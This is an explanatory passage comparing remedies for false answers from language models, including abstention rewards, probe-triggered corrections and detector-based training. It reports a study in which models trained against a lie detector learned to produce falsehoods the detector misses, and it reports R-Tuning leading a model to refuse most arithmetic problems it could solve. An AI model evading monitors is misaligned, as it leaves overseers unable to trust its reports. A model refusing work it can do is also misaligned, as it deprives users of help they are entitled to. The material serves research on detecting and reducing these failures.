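It also matters which questions a model declines. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no version of the Llama model could answer, the version trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. The version trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time.

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is a better test of needless refusals because the original model solved 83.0% of them. After training with the three-way reward, the model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. R-Tuning trained the model to say "I don't know" to any question that the original model failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the arithmetic problems, so it had evidently learned to decline a whole type of question that it could answer.

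The researchers also tried giving extra credit for abstaining on questions that the original model had never answered correctly, but this did not improve on the plain three-way reward. They suspect the labels became outdated, since the range of questions a model can answer changes during training.

A developer can still choose how cautious the model should be by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward only when the probability of being right is above (1 + a) / 2. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

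| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removes many errors while losing almost no right answers. Raising it to 0.5 removes fewer than four more errors per 100 questions and loses six right answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their main score also gives abstentions 0 points. A bank or a hospital might reasonably accept the extra refusals to avoid more errors.

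Training with this reward has the same difficulty with repeated falsehoods as semantic entropy. If the model names Freistetter in every response to a question, every response earns −1, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Some caution learned from other questions does seem to carry over, because wrong answers became rarer even among those that the trained model gave with high confidence. These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a much larger assistant could lose more or fewer right answers.

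### Probes that trigger corrections

At Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. The commit-abstain classifier also reads a model's internal activity, but it only decides whether to answer. Goodfire's system works on claims in long answers:

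1. One probe marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If that probability is above 0.7, Gemma receives the claim in a separate prompt and must keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. In training, another probe scores the retraction or correction. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring ones more likely.

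The probes learned from labelled examples to imitate the judgments of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini marked the claims in Gemma's answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, and used web search to check them. It also graded sample retractions and corrections. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The lower figure covers only the scoring during training.

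After training, the system wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one. Together, the trained model and the probes produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer reduced later false claims | 35 |
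| Retractions and corrections dealt with existing false claims | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction comes from the inserted corrections, which seem to make the following text more careful. Using the trained model without the probes would give only the first 10 points. The original Gemma with the probes and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31% without any reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit comes from monitoring the model as it writes.

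When the system inserted corrections, the monitor flagged only 56% of all false claims. Of the claims it flagged, 85% were false and the rest were true. The model corrected 22% of the false claims that were flagged and properly retracted 36%, leaving 42% unresolved. It therefore dealt with about a third of the false claims it still made.

The improvement did not come from saying much less, since the average answer with inserted corrections still contained 59 checkable claims, down from 64. The trained model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on nine other tests changed by at most one point. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down. Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the final answers, so its mistakes could have affected both. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk.

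Goodfire's system reduces false claims by using information from inside the model. Unlike AtMan, it acts on its signal, making the model re-evaluate the claim. The signal is also better suited to this purpose because the probes were trained on claims labelled true or false.

The probes also used information that Gemma's written output reflected poorly. In one test, the system chose among 256 candidate corrections using either the probes' scores or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The corrections chosen with the probes' scores resolved the false claim more often, by nearly 15 percentage points.

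### Can training defeat the detector?

A model trained with a detector's score as its reward may learn to produce whatever the detector accepts, including false claims. It could change its internal vectors so that the probe no longer works, or write text that scores well without being true.

Prasad and colleagues tried to block the first route by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read the corrections the new model wrote. The new model therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own vectors. During training, the share of corrections and retractions that Gemini judged successful rose, which suggests that the model learned the task. The probes also selected equally good corrections when run on the new model's vectors. The researchers caution that longer or stronger optimisation might change this.

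A frozen detector is not always enough. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained Llama models on about 65,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer contradicted information in the prompt. Their detector also used the original model's vectors. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a detected false answer −1, and an undetected false answer 2. This scoring imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood unless they are warned about it.

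If the detector catches a share t of the false answers, the average value of a false answer is:

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average false answer is therefore worth less than a true one when the detector catches more than a third of false answers. But a model can learn to produce the falsehoods that the detector misses, which are still worth 2. In some runs with GRPO, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive in this sense. With a sufficiently accurate detector, or a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO produced honest models. DPO, a training method that learns from existing pairs of answers instead of trying out new ones, kept the rate of deceptive answers below 25% at realistic detection rates.

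These rewards encouraged evasion much more than Goodfire's did, because they gave extra credit for an undetected falsehood. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to evade probes, but not that Goodfire's model did. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a program that could select actions that scored much higher on a reward built from a robot model's internal features, but did not make the robot more successful. A rising probe score is thus poor evidence of progress, and developers need to check the model's claims with a method that wasn't used in training.

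### Choosing a remedy

The remedies need different kinds of access and fail on different errors:

| Remedy | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a model to compare them | Guesses that vary | Falsehoods that the model repeats | About ten answers instead of one, plus comparisons |
| Reward for abstaining (Wei and colleagues) | The model's weights, questions with known answers, and a grader | Errors on questions where the model is often wrong | Many errors that appear in every attempt | One round of training; 24 to 45% of CRAG questions unanswered |
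| Probes and corrections (Prasad and colleagues) | The model's internals and labelled claims | False claims that leave a trace in the vectors | 44% of false claims in the main test | Labelling, training and up to 32 candidates per flagged claim |
| Probe on a second model (Tan and colleagues) | The second model's internals and labelled answers | Some repeated falsehoods | Errors that both models share | Running another model on each answer |

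An ordinary user can apply only the first of these, by asking again in a new chat and comparing the answers. Even if the answers agree, checking another source, by retrieval or by hand, could expose a falsehood they all share.

Developers can combine these methods. For example, they could train a model to abstain, run a probe on the answers it still gives, and reserve repeated sampling, which takes more compute, for cases where an error would do serious harm. Each added check can also withhold or flag true answers, so its value depends on how many errors remain after the earlier ones.

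Anthropic reports that its newer model, Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without documents. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Users who can easily check an answer might still prefer Mythos 5.1, but those who would act on it unchecked have more reason to prefer Mythos 5.
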